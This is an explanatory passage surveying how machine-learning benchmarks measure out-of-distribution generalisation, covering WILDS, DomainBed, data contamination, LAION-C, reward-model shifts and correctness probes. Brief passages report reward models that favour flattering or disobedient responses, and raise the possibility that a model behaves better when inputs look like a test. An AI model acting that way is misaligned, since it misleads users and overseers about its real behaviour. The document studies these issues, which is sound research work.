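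Like DomainBed, WILDS found that specialised training methods generally do not beat standard training (ERM). It tested three such methods and found a clear improvement only on the toxic comments, where the test data contains the same groups as the training data but in different proportions. There, a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group raised that group's accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. On the wildlife photos, IRM, another of the three methods, had a macro F1 score of 15.1, compared with 31.0 for ERM.

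### Has anything beaten ordinary training?

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six image datasets. For each dataset they picked two attributes, such as shape and colour, and trained the models to predict one of them. They then created the same three kinds of shift that Jeon and colleagues later combined: correlated, rare and missing values. They also varied the amount of training data and the number of wrong labels.

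Several methods beat the baseline, often by a lot, but none was best in every case. When the attributes were correlated, CycleGAN, a network that redraws each training image with another value of the irrelevant attribute, did best. When some values were rare, pretraining on ImageNet did best. Pretraining was also among the best methods overall when values were missing, but not on the breast cancer or wildlife data. Randomly changing the colours of training images was essential on two artificial datasets but hurt performance on the stained tissue images.

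The disagreement with DomainBed is smaller than it looks, because the two studies mean different things by ordinary training. On photographs, DomainBed's ERM included pretraining and data augmentation, whereas Wiles and colleagues started from a plain network and counted both as methods for improving it. They found that algorithms designed for domain generalisation gave limited improvements and were rarely much better than simple augmentation, which is similar to what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded.

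The question came up again for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on six datasets, with ERM and eight specialised methods. Every method got the same data, networks and number of attempts at finding good settings, and the researchers chose the settings on the training domains. These are some of the average accuracies, along with those of a model trained on the target domain:

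| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in unfamiliar kitchens (video, sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoon figures (video, sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Faults in motors at other speeds (vibration, sound) | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in videos (video, sound, text) | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, which is fair for sentiment and for the humans, animals and cartoons, where the 2.0-point lead is about as large as the variation between training runs. The description is harder to defend for the motors, where the best method made over a quarter fewer errors than ERM.

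On the other hand, the table shows the winner for each task after the fact, and a user would have to pick a method in advance. The method that won in the kitchens came last on the motors, slightly behind ERM. With newer networks for processing the video and sound, the largest lead in the kitchens was only 0.7 points. Some methods do help on some tasks, but there is still no reliable way to tell beforehand which one will.

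The last column is a test-to-test reference, which WILDS couldn't include. It shows that models fail for different reasons on different tasks. A model trained on the target motors makes almost no mistakes, so nearly all of ERM's errors there come from the shift. In the kitchens, even the model trained on the target gets 29% wrong, so most of ERM's 40% error rate would remain without the shift.

Adding training domains helped more than changing the method. On the motors, ERM scored 42.6% on average after training at one speed and 69.9% after training at three. Part of this 27.3-point gain may come from having more data, but it is more than three times the best method's lead over ERM.

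### What a pretrained model brings with it

Dong and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions from the web, without training it on any of the tasks. The largest version scored 91.1% on the humans, animals and cartoons, 20 points above the best specialised method, but only 33.0% in the kitchens. Web images probably include many cartoons but few first-person views of cooking. A domain missing from a benchmark's training data can therefore still appear in the model's pretraining data.

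Yu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that the same problem affects much older benchmarks. Most methods in this field start from a network trained to classify ImageNet photos, and many test domains also consist of photos. To see how much this matters, they trained such a network on the benchmark's own data in two ways: fine-tuning, which updates the whole network, and linear probing, which updates only the last layer and leaves the pretrained features unchanged.

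On Office-Home, which has pictures of everyday objects in four styles, linear probing averaged 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%, so letting the network learn more from the training domains made it worse on the test domain. Linear probing's advantage was largest on real photos. On the sketches in PACS, however, it scored 45.9% against fine-tuning's 77.1%. Fine-tuning also did better on Office-Home, by 57.3% to 43.4%, with a network pretrained on the same photos as the first network, but without their labels.

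They take this as evidence that ImageNet's labels leak information about the test domains. The pattern with photos and sketches supports this reading, but fine-tuning may also do worse because it can distort good general features, as they note. This could happen even if the pretraining data contained nothing like the test domain.

They then ranked ten methods again, starting from networks pretrained without labels. Fishr and SagNet, which had ranked third and fourth under the old rules, fell behind ERM. The averages are close, so a small change in score can change the ranking. Fishr, for example, went from 0.6 points above ERM to 0.3 points below it. MMD rose from tenth place to fifth with one of the new networks, but the researchers had also changed the range of settings it could use.

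SWAD, a method that looks for network parameters that can change slightly with little effect on error, came first in every ranking and beat ERM by 2.0 to 3.3 points in the three main ones. This is the strongest evidence here that a general-purpose method can improve on ordinary training, at least for these image datasets.

Yu and colleagues also recommend testing each trained model on several domains at once. DomainBed trains a separate model for each test domain, so someone who peeks at the test results can pick different settings for each one. Yu and colleagues measured how much peeking helps on NICO++, a set of photos grouped by background or conditions. Choosing settings separately for grass, outdoor and water scenes raised accuracy by 1.26 points over choosing without peeking. Choosing one group of settings for all three reduced the gain to 0.72 points. When they swapped the training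 and test domains, the gain fell from 0.49 to 0.10 points. These gains are small, but most differences between methods are small too.

Whether pretraining counts as a leak depends on what the score is for. A hospital buys a detector with its pretraining included, so it benefits if that pretraining has made the hospital's slides familiar to the model. But a researcher who wants to know which training method generalises best has to keep pretraining from determining the result.

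### Does the model know when it is wrong?

No model will withstand every shift, so it helps if a model is less confident where it is more likely to be wrong. The hospital can then send the doubtful cases to a pathologist. Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Shifts 2.0*, give this equal importance with accuracy and measure both with an error-retention curve:

1. Sort the model's predictions from most to least uncertain.
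2. Replace the most uncertain predictions with the correct answers, a few at a time.
3. After each step, calculate the error over the whole test set.
4. Plot the error against the share of predictions that are still the model's own.

The score is the area under the curve, and lower is better. A model can lower it by making fewer mistakes or by being most uncertain about the predictions it gets wrong.

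Suppose detector A is wrong on 15% of patches and its uncertainty is unrelated to its mistakes. The curve is a straight line from 0 to 0.15, and the area is 0.15/2 = 0.075. Detector B is wrong on 20% of patches, but they are the 20% it is most uncertain about. Its error reaches zero once the pathologist has taken over a fifth of the patches, and the area is 0.2²/2 = 0.020. B has the better score despite making a third more mistakes.

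Something similar happened when networks outlined the damage that multiple sclerosis causes on real brain scans. The training scans came from four places in France and the Netherlands. On scans from Ljubljana, single networks scored 48.4% on a measure of how well their outlines match the experts'. Running a network five times with random parts switched off, and combining the results, lowered the score to 44.7%. But disagreement between the five runs was a useful sign of error, and the area under the curve fell from 8.76 to 6.77. The same happened on hidden scans from Lausanne.

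An accurate model's confidence scores can still be a poor guide to which of its answers are wrong. In the study by Dong and colleagues, a method called CMRF was slightly more accurate than ERM on the humans, animals and cartoons, but its confidence scores were the least useful of the nine methods' for detecting mistakes.

The area under the curve is calculated as if the expert who takes over is always right, and it averages over every possible workload, including one where the expert does everything. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether uncertainty estimates help clinicians in practice. A hospital that knows how many patches its pathologists can recheck should compare detectors at that point on the curve. Detector B leaves fewer errors than A if they can recheck 10% of patches (10% against 13.5%), but more if they can recheck only 5% (15% against 14.25%).

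## Language models whose training data is unknown

Most of the tests described so far assume that someone knows what the model trained on. A benchmark that uses Python and C++ for training and Java for testing works for a model trained from scratch. But a language model has usually trained on much of the public web, which includes plenty of Java, and its developer rarely publishes the data. If the model does well on the Java test, the people who built the test can't tell whether it learned how programs work in general or just saw a lot of Java.

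### Several training distributions

A language model has no single training distribution P. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining uses a huge mixture of text, fine-tuning uses instructions paired with good responses, and later training may use people's preferences between responses. Each stage has its own distribution, so an input can resemble the data from one stage but not another. For example, a coding request in an unusual format may resemble a lot of pretraining text but nothing in the fine-tuning data. If the model gets it wrong, it has probably failed to follow the instruction, and training on more code may not help.

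Wang and colleagues call a stage's distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if only summary statistics or an unrepresentative sample are available, and unobservable if there is no sample. The pretraining data of proprietary models often falls into one of the last two categories. Without a sample from P, nobody can calculate the weights q(x)/p(x) for reweighting a score, or the distance d(P, Q) in the bound on the error.

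The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts the scoring rule, as well as the questions, as part of the test distribution. A model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goal or the form of the interaction changes.

### Test items in other words

Developers try to remove test items from their training data, mostly by searching for matching strings of text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training items that pose the same problem in different words. They could do this because the developers of the language model Olmo 3 publish its training data. They searched all of the data from the later training stages and 1% of the pretraining data for passages close in meaning to test items, then had another language model judge the closest matches.

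They found equivalents of every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a test from CodeForces, a programming contest site. All the standard cleaning methods together would have removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

To see how much this matters, they gave Olmo 3 extra training on reworded versions of half of a benchmark's items and tested it on the other half. They also tested it on a related benchmark:

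| Benchmark | Extra training | Accuracy on the other half | Accuracy on the related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning) | None | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR (reasoning) | Reworded items | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MBPP (programming) | None | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP (programming) | Reworded items | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by 20 points on items that had no duplicates in the extra training data, so holding out test items doesn't protect a benchmark from this kind of contamination. If the gain is limited to MuSR, it is distribution overfitting. The flat score on the related benchmark suggests this, but only weakly, because Olmo 3 was already scoring close to chance there. On MBPP the gain carried over, so the model seems to have become better at programming. Training on reworded logic puzzles from a third benchmark, ZebraLogic, barely helped even on ZebraLogic.

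In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items into 10,000 ordinary training examples, a rate based on what they had found for MBPP. All three models they tried scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other MuSR items than after training without the duplicates. But one training example in 20 was a MuSR problem, which may be a larger share than any single benchmark has in a real training set.

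They advise reporting each main benchmark alongside a related one on which the model scores well above chance.

### Is the term still useful?

Spiesberger and colleagues raise an objection to their own project. Developers may no longer need out-of-distribution generalisation if they can bring every common task into the training distribution. On this view the term is no longer useful, because the training distribution P has grown to include the test distribution Q.

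This is a good argument for common tasks that stay the same. But Wang and colleagues note that no training set contains private documents or facts from after training ended. A search tool can supply these, though the model's parameters can't. A user who doesn't know P also can't check whether a particular task is in it, and so still needs a test.

Others keep the term but treat it as a matter of degree. shash42 wants people to stop viewing "out of distribution" as a discrete, static concept, and adds that models do generalise to many unfamiliar requests, especially ones that combine familiar kinds. A forum post, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, pictures the training data as an island and uses forks as an example:

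- A new fork of a familiar design, seen from familiar angles, is near the island's edge.
- A fork with four tines is in a lake if the model has trained on forks with three and five, because training data surrounds it.
- A fork with six tines is in a bay, since it is ordinary in every respect but one.
- A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far out to sea.

According to the post, most evaluations are near the island's edge, so they are technically out-of-distribution but not by much.

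A single scale of distance may not be enough either. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal distinguish four types of out-of-distribution data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic. They warn that people may believe they have made general progress when their progress holds for only some of these types.

### Gains that shrink with distance

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how the effect of reinforcement learning changes with distance from the training problems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. They didn't know everything their models, two sizes of Qwen2.5, had seen in pretraining, but they chose the problems for this last stage of training themselves, so they could measure distance from those.

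They took 44,785 problems from four benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, and used a language model to turn each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. After grouping problems with similar meanings, they trained on the 2,000 closest to the centre of one group. They then sorted the remaining problems by distance from that centre and sampled 80 from each of five ranges. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the model before this training:

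| Distance from the training problems | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | +2.25 | +7.25 |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest | −3.75 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training for one distribution can harm performance on others. The steady decline in both models is fairly good evidence that the benefit shrinks with distance. The evidence of harm is weaker because the losses in the last row, at 1.25 points per problem, amount to only three problems out of 80 for the smaller model and two for the larger one.

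An ordinary test would have missed the decline. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training set and another on its test set, then scored both on the test set. After reinforcement learning, both copies of the larger model scored 74.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, up from 68.8% before the training. They take this as a sign that unseen test items no longer measure generalisation. The result may show only that reinforcement learning caused hardly any sample overfitting here. Fine-tuning the same model on worked solutions did cause it, with scores of 42.0% after training on the training set and 64.2% after training on the test set. Neither comparison can detect overfitting to the kind of problem that the two sets share.

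### Limiting the training data

Researchers can restore a clear difference between P and Q by controlling what the model trains on. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this on a small scale by training a language model from scratch on simple GPT-4-written stories, which should contain no typos, and then adding typos to a chosen share of the words in the test.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, did something similar with web images. CLIP had recognised objects in drawings and paintings much better than earlier networks, which were trained mostly on photographs. Some of the same researchers had already removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data, and CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were drawings, paintings and similar pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call this domain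 contamination, to distinguish it from the sample contamination caused by near-copies.

They labelled 19,000 images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from other pictures, and used it to collect 57 million photographs. A CLIP model trained only on these did noticeably worse on drawings. They conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". The original CLIP can recognise drawings and is still useful for that, but the result gives reason to doubt that it would do equally well with a style that is rare on the web.

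This method requires training a new model, which is too expensive for the largest ones. *OODBench* (2026) instead estimates how much a set of images overlaps with the training data of open vision-language models, and finds little overlap for most of them. It takes this as evidence that its test is also unfamiliar to closed models. This evidence is weaker because the closed models may have trained on different data.

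### Images unlike anything on the web

The other way to restore the difference is to build a test that the web is very unlikely to contain. ImageNet-C, the 2019 test with blur, noise and similar effects, no longer qualifies. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found images with the same effects in LAION, a large public collection of web images used to train many vision models.

They designed six artificial distortions to replace the old ones. From a larger pool, they kept those that should be very rare on the web and that test a useful skill, such as combining information from the whole picture. They applied each one at five intensities to 273 photos in each of 16 broad classes, which gave about 131,000 images. They set the highest intensity so that either people or a standard vision network could only guess, and the lower ones so that accuracy fell gradually.

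To check that the images were still recognisable, they took a large network pretrained on LAION and trained it further on other photos with the same distortions:

| Distortion | Effect on the photo | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with pictures of a similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Rebuilds it from bent vertical strokes | 51.2% | 93.6% |
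| Glitched | Shifts horizontal strips and colours | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a grid | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Covers it with patches of other images | 24.6% | 67.4% |

This is close to the test-to-test reference that WILDS lacked. The network scored 99.8% on undistorted photos and averaged 57.2% on distorted ones, and the extra training raised that average to 87.7%. So about 30 of the 43 points lost were due to unfamiliarity with the distortions, and the rest to images that are hard even after the extra training. The split is approximate, because the network may have learned tricks that work only for these six distortions.

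Li and colleagues give two other reasons to think that LAION-C is further from the web than ImageNet-C is. Models score lower on LAION-C, but this is weak evidence because the researchers chose distortions that models found difficult. LAION-C is also further from LAION on a measure of distance between image collections, at about 70 compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

Across nine models pretrained on LAION data, scores had a standard deviation of about 27% on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10% on older out-of-distribution sets. A wide spread makes it easier to tell models apart, but these figures probably exaggerate the advantage. Nine average scores can only have a standard deviation of 27 points if the best and worst are more than 50 points apart, so the figure may also include differences between distortion intensities. The researchers also set the intensities to take accuracy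 from nearly perfect down to guessing, which spreads out the scores more than an easier test could.

In a laboratory experiment with 19 people, the best models matched or beat the best human on most of the distortions. This suggests that the strongest vision models are also good at effects they haven't seen before.

The images in a test like this are unlike anything on the web, but they are also unlike most images that users have, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model would work in a new hospital or with a new camera. The distortions are also now public. Li and colleagues ask people not to train on them, but anyone can generate more, as their own experiment showed.

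### The mix of prompts

For language models, Q is often as unclear as P. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that to average over a benchmark's prompts is to treat them as a random sample of what users will ask, which they rarely are. If seven of twelve prompts are about maths, a model that is good at maths may rank first, even if most users want help with writing.

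Siska and colleagues tested how much a benchmark's mix of prompts affects its scores, using four benchmarks and models from the time of GPT-4 and Llama 2. They weighted the prompts at random 100,000 times and recalculated every score each time. On three of the benchmarks, a model's accuracy varied by up to 10%. On ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the top two models swapped places in about half of the weightings. On a test of summarising news stories, there were almost no swaps.

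Most of this variation is ordinary sampling error, because drawing random weights has much the same effect as drawing a new sample of prompts from the same source. A model with 80% accuracy on 1,200 prompts has a standard error of 1.2 points, so the highest and lowest of 100,000 reweighted scores would be about 10 points apart by chance alone. The ANLI result means that the top two models on that benchmark were practically tied.

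Their other experiment is more relevant to a change in the mix of prompts. They grouped prompts that the same models tended to get right or wrong, then gave more weight to the typical or the unusual prompts in each group. Some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking. Someone choosing a model could weight the prompts to match their own use, as long as the benchmark includes the kinds of prompt they need.

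*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) rephrased benchmark questions and concluded that benchmarks may rank models reasonably well but overestimate how good they are. The same pattern often appears with images.

### Judging whether a response follows instructions

Unknown training data matters for safety too, because developers want a model to behave well in situations they can't check. *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) studies reward models, which judge responses and can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers can train a reward model on instructions whose results people can assess, such as a request for a healthy grocery list. They then need it to judge responses to much harder instructions, such as a request for a major advance in science.

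Nobody can test that directly, so Clymer and colleagues built 69 distribution shifts as stand-ins. In each, a reward model is trained to pick the better of two responses on one set of instructions, then tested on another set. Some shifts are large, for example from programming to American history. Others test for a particular mistake, such as favouring a response that flatters the user.

The researchers scored the models with two ratios:

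elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

S is accuracy on the new instructions after training on the old ones. T is the accuracy of a model trained on the new instructions, or on a version of them without misleading cues. It plays the same role as a test-to-test reference. Z is the accuracy of always picking the response that is more predictable under the original language model, with no further training.

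LLaMA-30B, a language model from 2023, did well on the large shifts. After training on programming, it judged responses about American history with 84% accuracy, which is an elicitation of 87%. It did much worse on the shifts that probed for mistakes. For instance, when an instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying it, the model often rated the disobedient response higher. Larger models did better on the large shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones.

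Across all the shifts, the reward model's choices matched the more predictable response 70% of the time and the correct one 66% of the time. It seems to have learned a rule closer to "prefer the response that resembles internet text" than to "prefer the response that follows the instruction". On most ordinary instructions, both rules pick the same response, much as grass and the animal's shape both identify a cow. Clymer and colleagues looked for the cause and found only weak evidence. Fine-tuning may tend to pick up features that were common in pretraining.

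They then collected 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark, GENIES, and compared seven training methods. These are the results for two of them:

| Method | Trained and tested on the same instructions | Differential elicitation on GENIES |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, an economical form of fine-tuning | 94% | 4% |
| Mass Mean Shift, which uses a direction in the model's internal activity | 86% | 12% |

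An ordinary test would rank LoRA above Mass Mean Shift, but GENIES ranks Mass Mean Shift higher, partly because Clymer and colleagues picked shifts on which standard fine-tuning did badly. The two methods tied at 7% on the full set of large shifts, and Mass Mean Shift led by 14% to 9% on the full set of probing shifts. Even Mass Mean Shift was close to chance, or worse, on six of the 15 shifts in GENIES. A method that matched T on every shift would have scored about 48%.

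### Reading a model's internal activity

Mass Mean Shift is related to a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Some probes estimate whether the model's answer is correct. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed papers on such probes and found that 54% tested robustness under only one type of shift. No two papers used the same combination of shifted datasets.

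They then trained more than 2,000 probes themselves, on two language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. The test datasets stayed the same while the training data became less and less like them. The score shows how well a probe ranks answers from reliable to unreliable, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The last column comes from a baseline that needs no training, the probability that the language model gave to its own answer. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on questions with short answers:

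| Training data for the probe | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe beats the baseline on familiar data but does worse than it everywhere else. Of the probes tested on short answers, only one beat the baseline under any shift, by 0.59 to 0.57, and it was a hybrid that included the baseline as a component. Yet 46% of the surveyed papers left out a strong baseline of this kind.

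The choice of layer matters a great deal on unfamiliar data, though it looks minor on familiar data. Stacey and colleagues think the information about correctness is still there after a shift, because probes trained on the new data can find it. The relationship between the model's activity and correctness seems to change, which for the original probe amounts to a concept shift.

On longer answers, the middle-layer probe fell from 0.32 on familiar data to between 0.03 and 0.12 on the rest, though the baseline was no better than chance there. These results depended on how the researchers measured correctness. In a follow-up experiment with long answers, a probe trained and tested with the same automatic measure scored 0.39 on familiar data, while one trained with a language model's judgements and tested with the automatic measure scored −0.08. That supports counting the scoring rule as part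 of the test distribution.

All these experiments are about uncertainty, so they don't show how well probes for deception or other bad behaviour generalise. But a developer who wants to rely on such a probe should test it under several kinds of distribution shift and compare it with a simple baseline each time.

A model may also recognise the distribution of inputs used to test its behaviour. If it behaves better when inputs look like a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

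## What a dataset must have to test generalisation to changing conditions

Benchmark builders can avoid many of the problems described so far by choosing their data carefully. Two groups of researchers have published lists of what to look for.

Koh and colleagues required three things of a dataset before they put it in WILDS:

1. The change from training to test data substantially lowers the performance of ordinary models.
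2. The split and the metric reflect a real use of the model, in the judgement of experts in that field.
3. The training data contains enough information to make success possible, such as several domains, each labelled.

The other list is for imitation learning, in which an agent learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) ask for a challenging task, a significant change between training and evaluation, control over that change, and a way to inspect the agent's mistakes.

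Gavenski and Rodrigues show that conditions don't change significantly in popular benchmarks in their field. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough momentum to climb a hill, and an average score of −110 or higher counts as solving the task. They recorded one successful attempt, which scored −106.5, and replayed the same actions from 100 other starting positions without checking where the car was. These replays scored −104.9 on average. In Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, they copied the expert's action from the most similar recorded situation at each step. This scored 3,530, against 3,536 for the expert. A learned agent can therefore match the expert on these tests without generalising much.

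The Labyrinth benchmark generates small mazes and ensures that none appears in both the training and test sets. The simplest method tested, with long training and a larger network, solved all 100 training mazes but only 53% of the test mazes. All the mazes in this experiment came from one generator and had the start and goal in the same corners, so it is close to an i.i.d. test with duplicates removed. Benchmark builders can create a larger shift by moving the start and goal.

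Neither list requires more than one test domain, protection against repeated use, or a check of whether a shortcut would still work on the test data.

### Nine criteria

The following list combines the two published ones with what the evidence in earlier sections requires:

| Requirement | What goes wrong without it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The task and labelling rule are the same throughout | A model that learned the old rule well gets marked wrong | Have annotators from different domains label the same items |
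| Every item has a domain label | Averages hide failures, and related items look independent | Look for each item's source, date and device |
| There are several test domains | One unusual domain decides the result | Count the domains in the test set alone |
| Test domains are absent from training | Remembering the training data is enough | Search for shared sources, and try replaying training answers |
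| The kind and size of each shift are known | Nobody can tell what a low or high score is a response to | Measure the shift, and compare with a random split |
| The problem is solvable | Every model fails, whatever it has learned | Train a reference model on some data from the test domains |
| Relying on a spurious feature costs accuracy | The shortcut wins | Score a model that sees only the suspected feature |
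| The changes resemble ones that occur | Success may not carry over to real use | Ask the people who would use the model |
| There is protection against repeated use | Developers gradually fit the test domains | Count the test domains still in reserve |

A benchmark should report separate scores for groups that were present in training, as well as for those that were not. A hospital testing a detector for its own use should apply its own labelling rule.

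Two of the requirements can conflict, because a well-specified split, on which relying on the shortcut lowers accuracy, may have to be less typical of real sites. A dataset can satisfy both if it includes some typical test domains and some where the shortcut fails, and results on the two groups are reported separately.

A test's realism also depends on more than the source of its data. Koh and colleagues separately assess how realistic the data, the task and metric, and the split between training and test data are. For example, training a pedestrian detector on daytime photos and testing it on night photos uses real data but an unrealistic split, since any reasonable training set would include some night photos.

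The metric can change the conclusion too. On the wildlife photos, ordinary models' accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6% on new cameras, but their macro F1 score, which gives every species equal weight, fell from 47.0 to 31.0. About a third of the photos contain no animal, and each counts as much towards accuracy as a photo of an endangered species. Ecologists often care most about rare species, so macro F1 is more useful to them.

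### Should a benchmark require a drop?

The list of nine leaves out WILDS's first criterion, that a change must hurt models' performance, because keeping only such changes would overrepresent failures. According to Stanford AI Lab's summary, WILDS left out datasets if performance didn't drop substantially or if the differences in performance had causes other than distribution shift.

The police stops described earlier are an example of the second reason. These are some of the other results that Koh and colleagues obtained on datasets they left out:

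| Task | Change | Score on familiar data | Score on changed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the objects in driving photos | From all hours to outside daytime only | 87.1% | 89.7% |
| Naming the objects in driving photos | From New York to California | 87.9% | 86.9% |
| Predicting where the protein MAX binds to DNA | To new types of cell | 64.9 | 59.6 |
| Predicting where the protein JUND binds to DNA | To new types of cell | 54.1 | 42.9 |

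The scores for the proteins are average precision. Koh and colleagues did not consider the drop for MAX significant, and they did not trust the larger drop for JUND because training on it was too unstable. They also found only modest drops for many of the changes they tried in Amazon and Yelp reviews, including new years and new kinds of product.

Anyone who looks only at the ten datasets in WILDS will overestimate how often a change of conditions is harmful, and will miss that the same change can harm one task but not another. Other researchers had found that models do worse at night on the same driving photos when they have to locate or outline the objects. Koh and colleagues suggest that noticing a car's tail lights in the dark is easier than drawing an accurate box around the car. A developer would want to know which tasks suffer at night before collecting more night photos.

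Requiring a drop in performance also makes the criterion depend on the models of the time. If next year's models do equally well on P and Q, the dataset no longer meets the criterion, even though the shift is the same and the models have become better at handling it.

Requiring a performance drop is reasonable for WILDS, which exists mainly to help people develop better training methods, because a method can't show an improvement where nothing is wrong. Koh and colleagues also describe the excluded datasets in detail, so the information isn't lost. But a benchmark meant to show how well models generalise would do better to choose shifts because they happen in practice, and to publish the drop whatever its size. A small drop is informative as long as the test could have detected a large one. Builders can check this by including a model they know relies on a shortcut and seeing whether it fails.

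### Whether any model could pass

The protein data also shows why a low score on new domains isn't enough to establish that distribution shift is the cause. For JUND, models trained and tested on a single type of cell averaged 62.4, but models trained on several types averaged 54.1 on those same types. The models trained on several types could not fit them all at once, even with data from each. Koh and colleagues concluded that either the networks were too limited or the inputs lacked necessary information. A new method for handling distribution shift would probably fix neither problem.

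For MAX, they also tried a split in which liver tissue was the only test domain. The score fell from 68.3 on familiar cell types to 45.0 on liver. A model trained on liver scored 57.6, so about 11 of the 23 points came from liver being harder to predict, and the other 13 from the shift. On this split, training runs that did better on the validation cell type tended to do worse on liver, so choosing a model by its validation score would have tended to select a bad one.

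A task can be solvable in principle without being learnable from the training data. A simple search algorithm can solve every maze in Labyrinth, but this doesn't prove that 100 example mazes are enough to learn how to solve them. Similarly, if a hospital abruptly changed how it carries out a procedure, pathologists would know about the change, but a model couldn't learn from the old data how to handle it.

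### Measuring the kind and size of a shift

Zhang, He and colleagues, in *NICO++*, propose two measures for comparing datasets. In their simplest form, these are

covariate shift = ½ · Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

concept shift = the share of inputs to which the labelling rules of P and Q give different answers

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of an input x under P and Q. The share can differ depending on whether the inputs come from P or from Q, so Zhang and colleagues report both the larger and the smaller figure.

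They use the larger one to derive a minimum error that no model can avoid:

error on Q ≥ concept shift − covariate shift − error on P

Suppose a new hospital sees the same mix of patches as the old one, but its pathologists label a tenth of them differently. The covariate shift is 0 and the concept shift is 0.10. A detector that is wrong on 1% of patches at the old hospital will be wrong on at least 9% at the new one, whatever its training method. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark should have a large covariate shift, to make it challenging, and a small concept shift, to make it solvable.

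This table gives their estimates, using the larger figure for concept shift:

| Dataset | Domains | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Four image styles | 0.325 | 0.537 |
| DomainNet | Six image styles | 0.302 | 0.612 |
| Office-Home | Four image styles | 0.238 | 0.505 |
| NICO++ | Ten backgrounds and conditions | 0.338 | 0.192 |

NICO++ looks best on both measures, but the second, concept shift, is hard to interpret. Nobody has the true labelling rules in a form that can be applied to any image, so Zhang and colleagues estimated each domain's rule with a model trained on that domain. A concept shift of 0.537 for PACS would mean that people from different domains label over half the images differently, but people call a dog a dog in both photos and sketches. The figure is probably high because models trained on photos can't recognise sketches. A benchmark is supposed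 to detect this failure to generalise, and selecting for a low figure could favour datasets on which models already generalise well. To measure concept shift itself, a dataset builder needs people from both domains to label the same items.

The covariate measure also doesn't measure whether a shortcut still works. In the cows and camels example, the covariate shift is 0.90 between the farm photos and the dry-country photos, where the background rule fails. But if a test showed only new breeds on the usual backgrounds, the covariate shift would be 1, the maximum, and the background rule would still be right 95% of the time.

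### How many domains

Wang, Wu and Zhang argue in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* that domain generalisation methods have disappointed because benchmarks supply too few training domains. The seven datasets in DomainBed have three to six domains each.

Their theorem concerns excess error, which is how much more often a classifier is wrong than the best possible one. In the worst case, for any learning method,

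excess error ≥ c · min( (m − 1)/(E·h), √((m − 1)/E) )

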